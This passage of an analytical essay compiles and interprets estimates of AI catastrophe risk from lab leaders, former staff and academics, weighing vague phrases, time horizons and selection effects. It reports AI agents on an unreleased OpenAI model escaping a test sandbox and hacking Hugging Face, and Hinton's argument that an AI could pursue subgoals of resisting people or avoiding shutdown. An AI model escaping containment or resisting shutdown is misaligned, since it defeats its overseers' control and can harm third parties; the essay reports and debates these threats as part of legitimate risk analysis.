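| Jan Leike, OpenAI | 2023 | 10–90% | Doom, not defined | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Autumn 2023 (probable) | 10–25% | Catastrophe on the scale of civilisation | None |
| Benjamin Mann, Anthropic | July 2025 | 0–10% | Existential or other extremely bad outcome | None |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 17 September 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None |
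| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 30 April 2026 | Accepts the interviewer's 10–25% | "Civilizational collapse" (interviewer's words) | None |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | 8 September 2026 | More than 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years |

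## What OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's leaders and researchers have said

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have talked about AI catastrophe for years, but neither is known for giving a probability like Dario Amodei's 25%. They describe the risk with phrases such as "very low" and "non-zero". The numbers connected with their companies come from one DeepMind co-founder, who answered a question in 2011, and from researchers who had already left.

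### Sam Altman before 2026

Altman's most quoted remark, which sounds like the most pessimistic thing any lab leader has said, predates OpenAI. The headline of *Quote of the day by OpenAI co-founder Sam Altman* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", "but in the ...". He said it on stage at a technology conference in June 2015, when he was president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups.

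The line works as a dark joke, in which an investor treats the end of the world as a minor drawback of a promising market. That makes it poor evidence of what he believed, although "probably most likely" literally means a chance above 50%, with no time limit. A blog post he had written that February is a better guide because he was plainly serious. In it he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", which ranks AI above other threats but doesn't give a probability for any of them. Someone could have written it whether they put AI at 60%, or at 1% and everything else at 0.1%.

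In January 2023, soon after the release of ChatGPT, an interviewer asked Altman for the best and worst cases for AI. He said the worst was "lights out for all of us". He did not say how likely that was, though people sometimes cite the phrase as a prediction. He also said he was more worried in the short term about people misusing AI by accident.

He ranked his fears again in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, recorded on 17 October 2025. According to the introduction to Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he worried more about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover. An AI system might, for example, change what millions of people believe without anyone having planned it. The ranking doesn't show how likely he thought either outcome was. He may have worried more about persuasion because he thought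 it was more likely, or because fewer people were working on it.

### Altman's statements in 2026

Altman gave his clearest answer on 30 July 2026, when a reporter from the celebrity news site TMZ asked him on Capitol Hill for the percentage chance that AI wipes out humanity. He said the odds were "very low" but declined to give a number or even a range (TMZ, *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity*, 2026). He said anyone willing to put an exact number on doomsday must be better than he is at statistics or at predicting the future.

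The event is extinction, and the question set no time limit. TMZ also sums up his answer as AI "probably" not killing everyone, which is a much weaker claim than saying the odds are very low, because "probably not" is consistent with a 40% chance of extinction.

He said this shortly after OpenAI's worst known safety failure. During a test, AI agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model had escaped their controlled environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune was covering the breach by 22 July, so he knew about it when he spoke. He still described the odds of extinction as very low, though he later called the breach a wake-up call.

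By September Altman sounded graver. In an Axios interview on 2 September (Allen, 2026), he said that models were becoming superhuman in many ways and "we are just sailing in unknown waters". He also said, "I don't want to go too doomer here," and that things had "gone quite well so far". His sailing metaphor conveys uncertainty but doesn't indicate whether he thinks the probability of catastrophe is high or low. The good record so far is not very reassuring if most of the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. Altman partly concedes this when he says that the challenge gets harder as models become more capable, although he thinks the tools for meeting it are improving too.

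After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Altman posted on X that there were "two ways AI progress could go very badly": people could lose control of AI, or a single person, company or country could use it to gain enormous power (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). He had named the same two fears in an interview with the podcaster David Senra on 23 August, according to a Chinese summary (虎嗅网, 2026, *Sam Altman最新访谈*), so he did not first raise them in response to Coxon.

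TMZ asked Altman only about AI wiping out humanity, so his "very low" doesn't cover his second fear, that a company would use AI to impose its views on the world. By his own account that would also be a catastrophe, but everyone might survive it. His probability of any kind of catastrophe must therefore be at least as high as his probability of extinction, and could be far higher.

On 11 September Altman gave an hour-long interview to Alyson Shontell, the editor-in-chief of Fortune. Her longest article on it, *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?* (Shontell, 2026), paraphrases him as saying that a 10% risk of AI killing everyone by the end of the decade is unacceptable, that nobody should take such a risk, and that OpenAI has not and would not. This risk appears to combine Evan Hubinger's probability with Coxon's deadline, so Altman was rejecting an estimate that neither man had made.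 Her newsletter, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s exclusive interview with Fortune’s Alyson Shontell* (Shontell, 2026), also combines the two, attributing to an Anthropic researcher a greater than 10% chance of extinction by 2030.

If he was sincere, his answer implies that he thinks OpenAI's own work has less than a 10% chance of killing everyone by 2030. His overall p(doom) could still be above 10%, because he might think that other companies pose a greater danger or that most of the danger comes after 2030.

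Shontell's earlier account of the interview, *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (2026), paraphrases Altman as saying that no gamble with humanity is acceptable. He can't have meant this quite literally, because he didn't think the risk was zero. In the transcript published in Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he says the technology has reached a point of "great potential and real risk".

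In an interview published on 5 October, Altman told Politico that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, explains that Altman meant harms such as hacks, scams and misuse, and that he excluded the worst risks, such as a serious loss of control. Altman was saying which harms are worth tolerating, not how likely they are, so the interview adds nothing to his answer in July.

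Altman made a near-quantitative statement in the other interview, with Vanity Fair. According to 赵's Chinese-language report *Altman深度访谈*, he accepted that the probability of AI ending human civilisation was "non-zero" and said this was one of the reasons for founding OpenAI. The quoted phrase is translated back from Chinese, so any record should use the original English. Asked about the view that talk of extinction is marketing or a way to keep out competitors, he agreed that some people were using it as an excuse to concentrate power, but said this did not mean the risk wasn't real.

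"Very low" in July and "non-zero" in October are compatible, since a very low probability can still be above zero, though "non-zero" sounds more worried. He was also answering about the end of civilisation, which people could survive, rather than extinction. His tone changed over the summer, and his estimate may have changed too, but the phrases are too vague to tell.

### OpenAI researchers

Jason Wolfe, the OpenAI researcher who replied to Hubinger, wrote in a post that Zeteo reproduces that he does not know his probabilities "on literal extinction". He added that AI is developing at a "frankly terrifying pace", and that at this pace humanity would be "quite lucky" to find and stay on the narrow path between the bad outcomes.

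People don't usually call an outcome lucky if they expected it. If Wolfe meant the word in its ordinary sense, he thinks the probability of some bad outcome at the current pace is above 50%, more than twice Amodei's 25%. His bad outcomes may include much milder ones than Amodei's, and he might be far more hopeful if development slowed down. Even so, his may be one of the most pessimistic views that anyone working at a frontier lab has expressed.

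Daniel Kokotajlo worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI until April 2024, when he resigned because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached human-level AI. That June he told the New York Times that his p(doom) was 70%. The newspaper described this as the probability that advanced AI will destroy or catastrophically harm humanity, and gave no time limit. His figure is not directly comparable with Hubinger's figure of more than 10%, because catastrophic harm covers much more than extinction.

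### Google DeepMind and Google

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, gave the only well-known range from anyone now leading either lab. His 2011 answer, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%", is usually cited as a probability of extinction, but it had an unusual time limit, covering only extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI. Legg said he expected humans to go extinct eventually, and that this happening within a year of such AI was very different from it happening within a million years.

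The range is therefore conditional, and its deadline moves with the arrival of human-level AI. In the same interview, Legg gave a 50% chance that such AI would exist by 2028, and he repeated that forecast in 2023. If he still held both views, his probability of extinction by the end of 2029 from this cause would be between

0.5 × 5% = 2.5% and 0.5 × 50% = 25%

The calculation is only a rough guide because the interviewer had asked about AI that nobody could show to be safe, and Legg may have expected some human-level systems to be safer than that. He has often publicly updated his forecast for when human-level AI will arrive, but has not given a comparably well-known update on extinction, so it would be a mistake to treat 5–50% as his current estimate.

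Hassabis has been more consistent but vaguer. In 2024 he called the risk "non-zero". When the podcaster Lex Fridman asked for his p(doom) in July 2025, he said he didn't have one, because a number would imply precision that did not exist, but he called the risk "definitely non-zero" and "probably non-negligible". The second phrase is more informative because it excludes probabilities small enough to reasonably ignore, though even a one in a thousand chance of the end of humanity would be hard to ignore.

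Hassabis's most recent major statement is an essay from July 2026. TechRadar's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for 'urgent action'* quotes him as writing that artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain, is "probably only a few short years away". He calls for "urgent action" on the risks. "Probably" implies a chance of more than 50% that AGI will arrive that soon, but the essay gives no probability for what happens afterwards. If he thinks most of the danger comes from AGI, expecting it sooner would raise his probability of a catastrophe in the next decade even if his long-run estimate stayed the same.

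Sundar Pichai, who runs DeepMind's parent company, Google, called the underlying risk "pretty high" on Fridman's podcast in June 2025 but said he was optimistic. He argued that if the danger became great enough, all of humanity would have a reason to work together to prevent it. "Pretty high" is therefore his view of the risk before that response, and his p(doom) after allowing for it must be lower. His argument depends on people noticing the danger in time, so it is much weaker for a system that hides what it is doing until nobody can stop it.

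In the summer of 2026, Fortune asked Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, about extinction. She said the risk was "not zero" and that probability estimates were "just guessing", according to Basir (2026), in *Can AI cause human extinction?*. The article's headline describes her as sounding the alarm, which overstates a fairly mild answer. But she did say it would be irresponsible to stop talking about existential risks. She also warned that a catastrophe might be one that people had not foreseen, which is a good reason to be wary of a low estimate reached by considering known dangers one by one.

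Ibrahim, Altman, Hassabis and Legg all signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Because everyone's life is at stake, someone could reasonably sign it while putting the probability of extinction at 1% or less.

Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in June 2026, said at a summit in New Delhi on 23 October that AI had a one in three chance of killing humanity within ten years. According to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*, he described this as an intuitive judgement based on his experience in AI safety, not on a formal model. He also said, "It depends on what we do next," so his estimate presumably averages over better and worse decisions.

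Turner had used the same fraction earlier, in a Guardian essay on 14 September that put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly one in three. That passage gave no time limit. CNA covered his warning the next day in *Ex-Google DeepMind researcher adds to warnings that AI could 'kill all humans'* (2026). Because the headline is about extinction, a reader could easily have taken one in three as the chance of extinction rather than takeover.

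The two estimates are hard to reconcile if both are exact. A takeover could leave people alive, and it could happen after 2036. If AI killing everyone counts as a takeover, the two probabilities can be equal only if he thinks any takeover would happen within ten years and kill everyone. More likely, he uses one in three as a round number to express how worried he is, and he did not adjust it when the event changed. Or he may have become more pessimistic in those five weeks.

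In 2024, while still at DeepMind, he published an essay arguing that many of the standard arguments for extinction by AI were wrong. His estimate is somewhat more interesting because he has examined these arguments critically, but it is still an intuitive judgement.

### What "non-zero" and "very low" exclude

Strictly, "non-zero" means any probability above zero, so it covers both Yann LeCun's view that doom is less likely than a deadly asteroid strike and Kokotajlo's estimate of 70%.

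Many statisticians would go further and say that nobody should assign zero probability to anything that could possibly happen. Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it by a factor that reflects the new evidence. Zero multiplied by any factor is still zero, so a person who started at zero could never change their mind, however strong the evidence. On this view, a speaker who says "non-zero" is saying only that a catastrophe is possible.

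Listeners take a "non-zero" chance to mean more than a chance above zero, usually with good reason. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that people in conversation expect each other to be as informative as the situation requires. Someone who has eaten all the biscuits misleads a questioner by answering "I ate some", even though it is true. In the same way, a leader who thought the chance of catastrophe was 90% would mislead people by calling it non-zero, and one who thought it was one in a billion would normally call it negligible, so "non-zero" suggests a probability somewhere in between.

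The suggestion is weak, because speakers can cancel it without contradicting themselves, as in "It's non-zero, and in fact quite high." People also use the phrase for larger probabilities than Grice's reasoning would suggest. The Axios explainer published after Hubinger's post says that researchers had acknowledged "a non-zero chance" of AI killing off humanity in the next decade. Hubinger had said more than 10%, which readers could not have worked out from the Axios sentence alone.

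If lab leaders who put the risk at 1% are as likely to call it "non-zero" as those who put it at 20%, the phrase gives no reason to favour either number, though it does count against extreme estimates. A listener may reasonably infer that Hassabis and Ibrahim think the risk deserves attention, but not that their estimates are lower than Amodei's.

"Very low" is more informative because it sets a rough upper limit. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives such phrases fixed meanings in its reports, and uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%. Altman was using ordinary English, in which the limit depends on the subject. Most people would call a 1% chance of rain very low, but not a 1% chance of a plane crashing. For extinction, he could have meant 1% or one in a million, which is ten thousand times smaller, but it would be surprising if he meant 25%.

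The phrases can't be ranked by probability either. Someone who puts the risk at 2% could truthfully call it very low, non-zero, non-negligible or real, depending on the interviewer's question. Altman's wording sounds more relaxed than Hassabis's, but someone with that estimate could have used either.

### Refusing to give a number

Altman, Hassabis and Ibrahim refuse to give a number for similar reasons. They say nobody knows enough to justify one. This is a good objection to a precise figure such as 17.3%, but a weaker one to a wide range. Legg also thought nobody had a good estimate, but he answered 5–50%, which conveyed both his concern and his uncertainty. Turner gave a figure while admitting that it was intuitive.

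Altman's position is the hardest to defend, because "very low" is itself an estimate. To know that the odds are very low, he must have grounds for ruling out higher ones, and those grounds would let him give a rough upper limit, such as "under 5%". Hassabis avoids this problem because "non-zero" rules out only a probability of zero.

Refusing to give a probability does not show whether the speaker's estimate is high or low, and some people may not have settled on one. Their accompanying remarks are more useful. Altman's suggest a low probability of extinction, while Wolfe's suggest a high probability of things going badly in some way.

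### Current staff and people who have left

The former employees give much higher probabilities than the current leaders' words suggest. Kokotajlo gives 70% and Turner one in three, while Altman says "very low". The sample is too small to show that people tell the truth about AI once they have left, or that only pessimists leave, and the groups also differ in at least two other ways.

One is what they worked on. Kokotajlo and Turner were researchers whose job was to think about AI risk, whereas Altman, Hassabis, Pichai and Ibrahim are executives. A fairer comparison would be with researchers who have stayed. Wolfe still works at OpenAI and sounds more like Turner than like Altman. Hubinger still works at Anthropic, and his figure of more than 10% within ten years is compatible with Turner's one in three for the same event and period.

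The other is selection. People who think their employer is endangering the world have an extra reason to resign, so the pessimists among the staff will tend to be overrepresented among those who leave. An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a lab has 100 safety researchers, of whom 80 put p(doom) at 5% and 20 put it at 50%. The average is 14%. If ten of the worried researchers leave, and two of the others, the averages become:

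- people who left: (10 × 50% + 2 × 5%) ÷ 12 = 42.5%
- people who stayed: (10 × 50% + 78 × 5%) ÷ 88 ≈ 10%

The people who left appear four times as worried as the people who stayed, even though nobody has changed their mind or said anything untrue. Publicity widens the gap further, because a researcher who resigns with a warning gets interviews, while one who leaves for a better salary is probably never asked for an estimate.

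Current employees are not a representative sample either. People who considered the work intolerably dangerous probably would not have joined, so a lab's staff may be more optimistic than equally knowledgeable people elsewhere. Overall, people who understand these systems could be more or less worried than current employees' statements suggest.

Reasons for leaving also vary. Kokotajlo's resignation fits the pattern of a pessimist who had lost trust in his employer. But Turner wrote in July 2026 that he left after Google signed a deal with the Pentagon that lacked restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Someone with a p(doom) of 1% could have resigned for the same reason. Some people who leave also come back, as Paul Christiano did when he returned to OpenAI as a board member.

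The table gives the main statements in date order for each company. Positions are those the speakers held at the time.

| Speaker and position | Date | Words or figure | Event | Horizon or condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman, Y Combinator | June 2015 | "Probably most likely" (joking) | End of the world | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | January 2023 | "Lights out for all of us" | Worst case | No probability given |
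| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly OpenAI | June 2024 | 70% | AI destroys or catastrophically harms humanity | None |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 30 July 2026 | "Very low"; refused a number or range | AI wipes out humanity | None |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | 8 September 2026, US time | Does not know | Literal extinction | None |
| Jason Wolfe, OpenAI | 8 September 2026, US time | "Quite lucky" to avoid it | AI goes badly in some way | At the current pace |
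| Sam Altman, OpenAI | 5 October 2026 | "Non-zero" (translated) | End of human civilisation | None |
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction | Within a year of roughly human-level AI |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | 2024 | "Non-zero" | AI catastrophe, not defined | None |
| Sundar Pichai, Google | June 2025 | "Pretty high" | Doom, not defined | Before humanity responds |
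| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | July 2025 | "Definitely non-zero", "probably non-negligible" | Doom, not defined | None |
| Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind | Reported August 2026 | "Not zero"; refused a number | Human extinction | None |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | 14 September 2026 | Roughly one in three | AI takeover | None |
| Alex Turner, formerly Google DeepMind | 23 October 2026 | One in three | AI kills humanity | Ten years |

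## What Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and other academics have said

The academics disagree with one another far more than the lab leaders do. Yann LeCun has called a catastrophe less likely than a deadly asteroid strike, while Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, considers it almost certain. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio are in between. Their best-known figures, 10–20% and 20%, are similar to Dario Amodei's, but they mean different things.

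### Hinton's figures from 2023 to 2025

Hinton declined to give a number in his first widely reported answer. In March 2023, a CBS interviewer asked him for the chances of "AI just wiping out humanity" and told him he could laugh the question off. Hinton laughed, said the answer was somewhere between 0 and 100%, and added that it was "not inconceivable". A forum post, *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, transcribes the exchange because news articles were repeating "not inconceivable" without the rest of his answer, though in context the phrase is about as informative as "non-zero".

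He was still working for Google at the time and gave his percentages only after he left. He left that May after more than a decade there, partly to speak out about the dangers of AI, according to Fortune (2023).

| Date | Words or figure | Event | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | "Not inconceivable" | AI wipes out humanity | None |
| June 2024 | More than 50% (independent impression) | "The existential threat" | None |
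| June 2024 | 10–20% (all-things-considered estimate) | "The existential threat" | None |
| December 2024 | 10–20% | Human extinction | 30 years |
| April 2025 | 10–20% | AI takes control from people | None |
| After October 2024 | 20% | Catastrophic harm to humanity | 20 years |
| 9 September 2026 | About 10% is a reasonable estimate (translated) | AI kills all humans | Ten years, in the estimate he was asked about |

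Hinton has given the same range, 10–20%, for different events and time horizons. The December 2024 figure comes from a Guardian article headlined *‘Godfather of AI’ shortens odds of the technology wiping out humanity*. He had given the same range six months earlier, so his odds had not shortened since then. The newspaper was probably comparing it with an older figure of 10%.

In April 2025 Hinton told CBS that there was a 10–20% chance that AI would "take over". Fortune's *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub* quotes him as calling this a "wild guess". He gave the same figure for extinction within 30 years, though the takeover figure should probably be higher, because people might survive a takeover and he set no deadline for it. He seems to use 10–20% as a general answer to questions about AI disaster, much as Alex Turner uses one in three.

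Hinton also told CBS that the probability of an AI takeover was very likely more than 1% and less than 99%, and that "pretty much all the experts" could agree on that. LeCun's estimate is well below 1%, and Yampolskiy's is above 99%.

The 20% in the table comes from an interview Hinton gave to the journalist Nicholas Thompson some time after winning the Nobel Prize in October 2024. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* reports that he cautioned the audience there too that such numbers "are all just gut feelings".

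### His own view and his colleagues' views

In a June 2024 question-and-answer session with METR, an organisation that tests AI models, Hinton said his own estimate of the risk was more than 50%, but he did not usually give that figure because other people thought the risk was lower. He lowered it to 10–20% to account for the opinions of everybody he knew.

This is a reasonable thing to do. If colleagues who are equally well informed look at the same evidence and reach much lower probabilities, one explanation is that they have noticed something he missed. The simplest way to allow for this is a weighted average. As an invented example, suppose Hinton's own figure is 50%, his colleagues average 5%, and he gives his own judgement a weight of 22%:

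0.22 × 50% + 0.78 × 5% ≈ 15%

His real weights are unknown, but if he was averaging in this way, he gave his own view a weight of at most 40% and so trusted his colleagues' judgement more than his own. A higher weight would have put his estimate above 20% even if all his colleagues had said 0%, because 0.4 × 50% is 20%.

How far he should defer depends on why they disagree. If he has heard LeCun's reasons and found a mistake in them, he has less reason to move towards LeCun's estimate. The people he knows are also not a random sample of experts, and some of them may have adjusted their estimates after hearing his. He also seems to have misstated at least one person's view. If Anyone Builds It reports that he said earlier in the session that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the site's book, was 99.999% confident of disaster, and responds that this would be "an insane degree of confidence".

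The same site lists only Hinton's figure of more than 50%, while most newspapers print only 10–20%. Each report is accurate but omits his other figure. The lower figure better indicates what he would bet on, while the higher one better reflects how convincing he finds the arguments. The higher figure is also the one to use when pooling several people's estimates, because the lower one already includes other people's views.

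Hinton's 10–20% is close to Amodei's 10–25%, but the two figures may not be comparable. Hinton adjusted his for the views of others, and Amodei has not said whether he did the same. If Amodei's figure is an independent impression, the matching figure from Hinton is more than 50%, at least twice as high.

### Hinton in autumn 2026

On 9 September 2026, the day after Evan Hubinger's post, Hinton said on the BBC programme *Newsnight* that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate, although nobody really knew how to produce a good one. He also said it would be foolish to put the probability at only 1%. 凤凰网's *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026), a Chinese-language report based on a Business Insider article, summarises his remarks but mistakenly credits Hubinger's estimate to Jacob Coxon.

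Those last two remarks are in some tension. Someone who cannot choose between 5% and 30% could still have good grounds for ruling out 1%, but they would need to say what the grounds were. Hinton's reason was that people have never before dealt with a technology that might soon be smarter than they are. That is a good reason to be very uncertain, but it is less clear why it should favour 10% over 1%.

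He was more definite about timing. He had once thought the disaster might come in 30 to 50 years, then in 10 to 20, and now thought it might come in ten or less. If his 10% applies to the next ten years, he has become more pessimistic since December 2024, when he gave 10–20% for the next thirty. The exception would be if he already thought then that most of the danger would come early. Judged by the percentages alone, he would seem slightly less worried than before.

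Axios also quotes him telling CNN, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess." He was including himself. Any record of his figures should include this remark.

Later that month Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton on a New York Times podcast. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Huang said all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong and that his 10–20% was "not grounded on science". Hinton replied in the Guardian on 13 October that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific. He said nobody would get on a bus if they were told it had a 10% chance of crashing.

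The reply answers Huang's first complaint. A person who gives extinction a 10–20% chance thinks it probably won't happen, so they aren't wrong just because everyone is still alive. Huang's second complaint is harder to answer, because Hinton had said much the same to CNN. But the bus argument doesn't depend on an exact figure. Most people would also refuse to board a bus with a 1% chance of crashing, so the conclusion holds even if Hinton's estimate is ten times too high. It's less clear that it would hold if the estimate were a thousand times too high, which is roughly what LeCun thinks.

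By 20 November Hinton had warned of an AI "Chernobyl" in an interview for Channel 4 News, reported by Kennedy (2026) in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. The 1986 Chernobyl nuclear accident was a disaster, but nearly everyone in the world survived it, so the comparison should not be recorded as a new forecast of extinction.

### Bengio's 20%

Bengio's figure is unusual because he explained how he got it. In the July 2023 interview with Background Briefing, he said that he had been asking people to convince him not to worry, "because I'll be so much happier", and that nobody had. He then said, "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic."

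The reporter named two of the inputs. Bengio put the probability that AI reaches human-level capabilities within a decade at 50%. He put the likelihood that AI itself, or people using it, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale at more than 50%. Multiplying them gives:

0.5 × (more than 0.5) = more than 0.25

So the two inputs imply a probability above 25%, while Bengio said about 20%. The difference is small enough to be rounding, since he said "around, like", and the reporter may also have simplified what he said. But the article describes the figure as based on "several inputs", which suggests at least one more.

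A likely candidate is the chance that such an attack actually causes a catastrophe. People might stop it, or use other AI systems to defend themselves. If this is the missing step, its value follows from the others:

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.20

Bengio would then give a large-scale attack on humanity at most an 80% chance of succeeding. If he put the second input at 70% instead of 50%, that chance would be about 57%. This is a reconstruction, and he may have reasoned differently.

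The multiplication also leaves out any risk from the half of futures in which AI doesn't reach human level by about 2033, though human-level AI that arrives in 2040 could be just as dangerous. In the futures it covers, his probability of catastrophe is 20 ÷ 50, or 40%. If he thought later human-level AI was just as dangerous, and that it would arrive eventually, his overall probability would be 40% too. His 20% is therefore best recorded as the probability that human-level AI arrives within a decade and leads to catastrophe, with no deadline for the catastrophe itself.

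Bengio built the figure from his own assumptions, so it looks more like an independent impression than an all-things-considered estimate. Hinton's "more than 50%" is therefore the fairer comparison, and it puts the two men much further apart than 20% and 10–20% suggest. The events they describe also differ, because Bengio's "catastrophic" includes people misusing AI, and he did not say that everyone would die.

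He does not seem to have given a newer figure that is as well known. In later interviews he has mostly argued from how much is at stake. In October 2025, for example, he told the Wall Street Journal that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. The 1% is a limit on the risk he thinks society should tolerate, not his estimate of the probability. This argument has an advantage over his earlier one because it applies for anyone who thinks the probability is at least 1%, though it won't persuade those who agree with LeCun that it is lower.

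In October 2026, Bengio and Hinton joined about 400 scientists in signing an open letter. According to Constantin, the signatories called for an international body to set standards for containing AI models that can hack, and to record containment failures. Support for this proposal is consistent with almost any estimate of the risk above LeCun's. Bengio's 20% estimate was more than three years old by late 2026, and he gave it when ChatGPT was less than a year old.

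### LeCun's comparisons

LeCun prefers comparisons over percentages. In a remark reported in April 2024, he rated an AI catastrophe as less likely than an asteroid catastrophe, which does not fit well with Wikipedia's figure for him of less than 0.01%. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that an asteroid or comet causes an existential catastrophe in the next century at about one in a million. By that standard, LeCun's remark implies a probability below 0.0001%, a limit a hundred times lower than Wikipedia's.

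In September 2026 Axios reported LeCun as saying that any guess about p(doom) was a wild one, but that AI catastrophe was "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This is a much weaker claim than his comparison with an asteroid strike. Someone who gave nuclear war a 10% chance could make it while putting AI catastrophe at 2%, which is 200 times the Wikipedia figure. The newer remark doesn't show that LeCun has become more worried, since anything less likely than an asteroid strike is also less likely than nuclear war. But a reader who saw only that remark couldn't tell how confident he is.

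LeCun sounded as confident as ever in an interview at the end of that month. Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, reports that he isn't worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. The headline's "zero concerns" actually referred to the recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of their test environments, and neither phrase means that he put the probability of extinction at zero.

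On 12 October, LeCun told an audience in Seoul that AI taking over the world was science fiction (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). He said present AI is not smart enough to control humanity, because outside mathematics and software it mostly reproduces knowledge that people have already built up, and it doesn't understand the physical world well. He also argued that AI improves gradually in many different fields, so no superhuman system will appear suddenly and take over. With suitable safety standards, he thinks developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

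LeCun treats the incidents of 2026 as ordinary engineering failures. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini about the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. The agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, closed environments for running untrusted programs, but he called these "leaky and horribly designed". He has also argued for years that the urge to dominate comes from evolution rather than from intelligence, so an AI system would have no reason to want power unless someone gave it one.

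Hinton usually replies that AI would not need such an urge. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, quotes him as saying that AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people". An agent given a difficult goal breaks it into smaller steps, or subgoals. Almost any goal is easier with more resources and with nobody able to switch the agent off. An agent could therefore resist people because they were in the way of the task they had given it. If so, it isn't reassuring that OpenAI's agents were doing what they had been asked to do.

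This reply explains how a takeover could happen but doesn't show that it is likely, which is similar to the objection Amodei made in his January essay. A system might learn to ask permission, or to stop when told, as reliably as it learns to pursue its task.

Hinton and LeCun also disagree about whether people will be able to learn from mistakes. Aircraft became very safe partly because investigators studied each crash and engineers fixed what had caused it. Hinton doubts that this would work for AI: "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance." LeCun's point about gradual progress partly answers this, because it implies that smaller failures will come first and give people time to improve their designs. Whether that is enough depends on whether the small failures resemble the large one and whether a capable system would let people see its failures.

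Two of LeCun's remarks weaken his case. He makes an exception for software, but an AI would need to write software to build better AI, which is the route that worries Hubinger most. He also says that many labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, so they may fail to prevent accidents that he calls "totally preventable". His argument is about what competent developers could do, but a probability of catastrophe has to account for what actual developers are likely to do.

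Even if LeCun's argument is mostly right, it does not easily support a probability below 0.01%. Suppose someone is 90% sure that he is right and that the risk is then zero, but puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% if he is wrong. Their overall probability is 0.1 × 5%, or 0.5%, which is fifty times the figure on Wikipedia. LeCun's reasons could justify a probability well below Hinton's, but one below 0.01% requires near-certainty that none of them is mistaken.

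### Other academics

Michael I. Jordan, an emeritus professor at Berkeley and a pioneer of machine learning, rejects the question altogether. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper Libération, Cerf (2026) suggested to Jordan that he considered superintelligence absurd. Jordan preferred to call it a science-fiction term. He doesn't object to people discussing it as science fiction, but thinks it does great harm as the main public debate about AI.

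Much of Jordan's case is about who is worried. He describes them as naive 25-year-olds at AI companies, many without engineering backgrounds, and says that researchers do not share the fear. That description doesn't fit Hinton or Bengio, and *If Anyone Builds It* cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who had attended two academic AI conferences, in which 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome such as human extinction. Jordan may well be right about the culture of some companies, but that doesn't settle whether the danger is real.

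His scepticism is not unusual. In *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025), three of five academics answered no. Five people are too few to represent a profession, but academics like these rarely appear in lists of p(doom) estimates, which tend to include people who are famous or have given a striking number.

In a March 2023 blog post, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote that he might accept a risk of existential catastrophe as high as 2% in return for the answers to humanity's greatest questions. That figure was the risk he would tolerate, not his estimate of the probability. In October 2026 he gave a p(doom) of 5–50%, the same range that Shane Legg gave in 2011. If he still holds both views, the bottom of his range is more than twice the risk he would accept.

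David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, put the probability of "doom" at 85% in April 2025. He co-wrote a paper on how people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and government as AI replaces them, without any AI seizing power. His definition of doom probably includes this outcome, which many people would not count as a takeover, let alone extinction. That may explain part of the gap between his figure and Hinton's.

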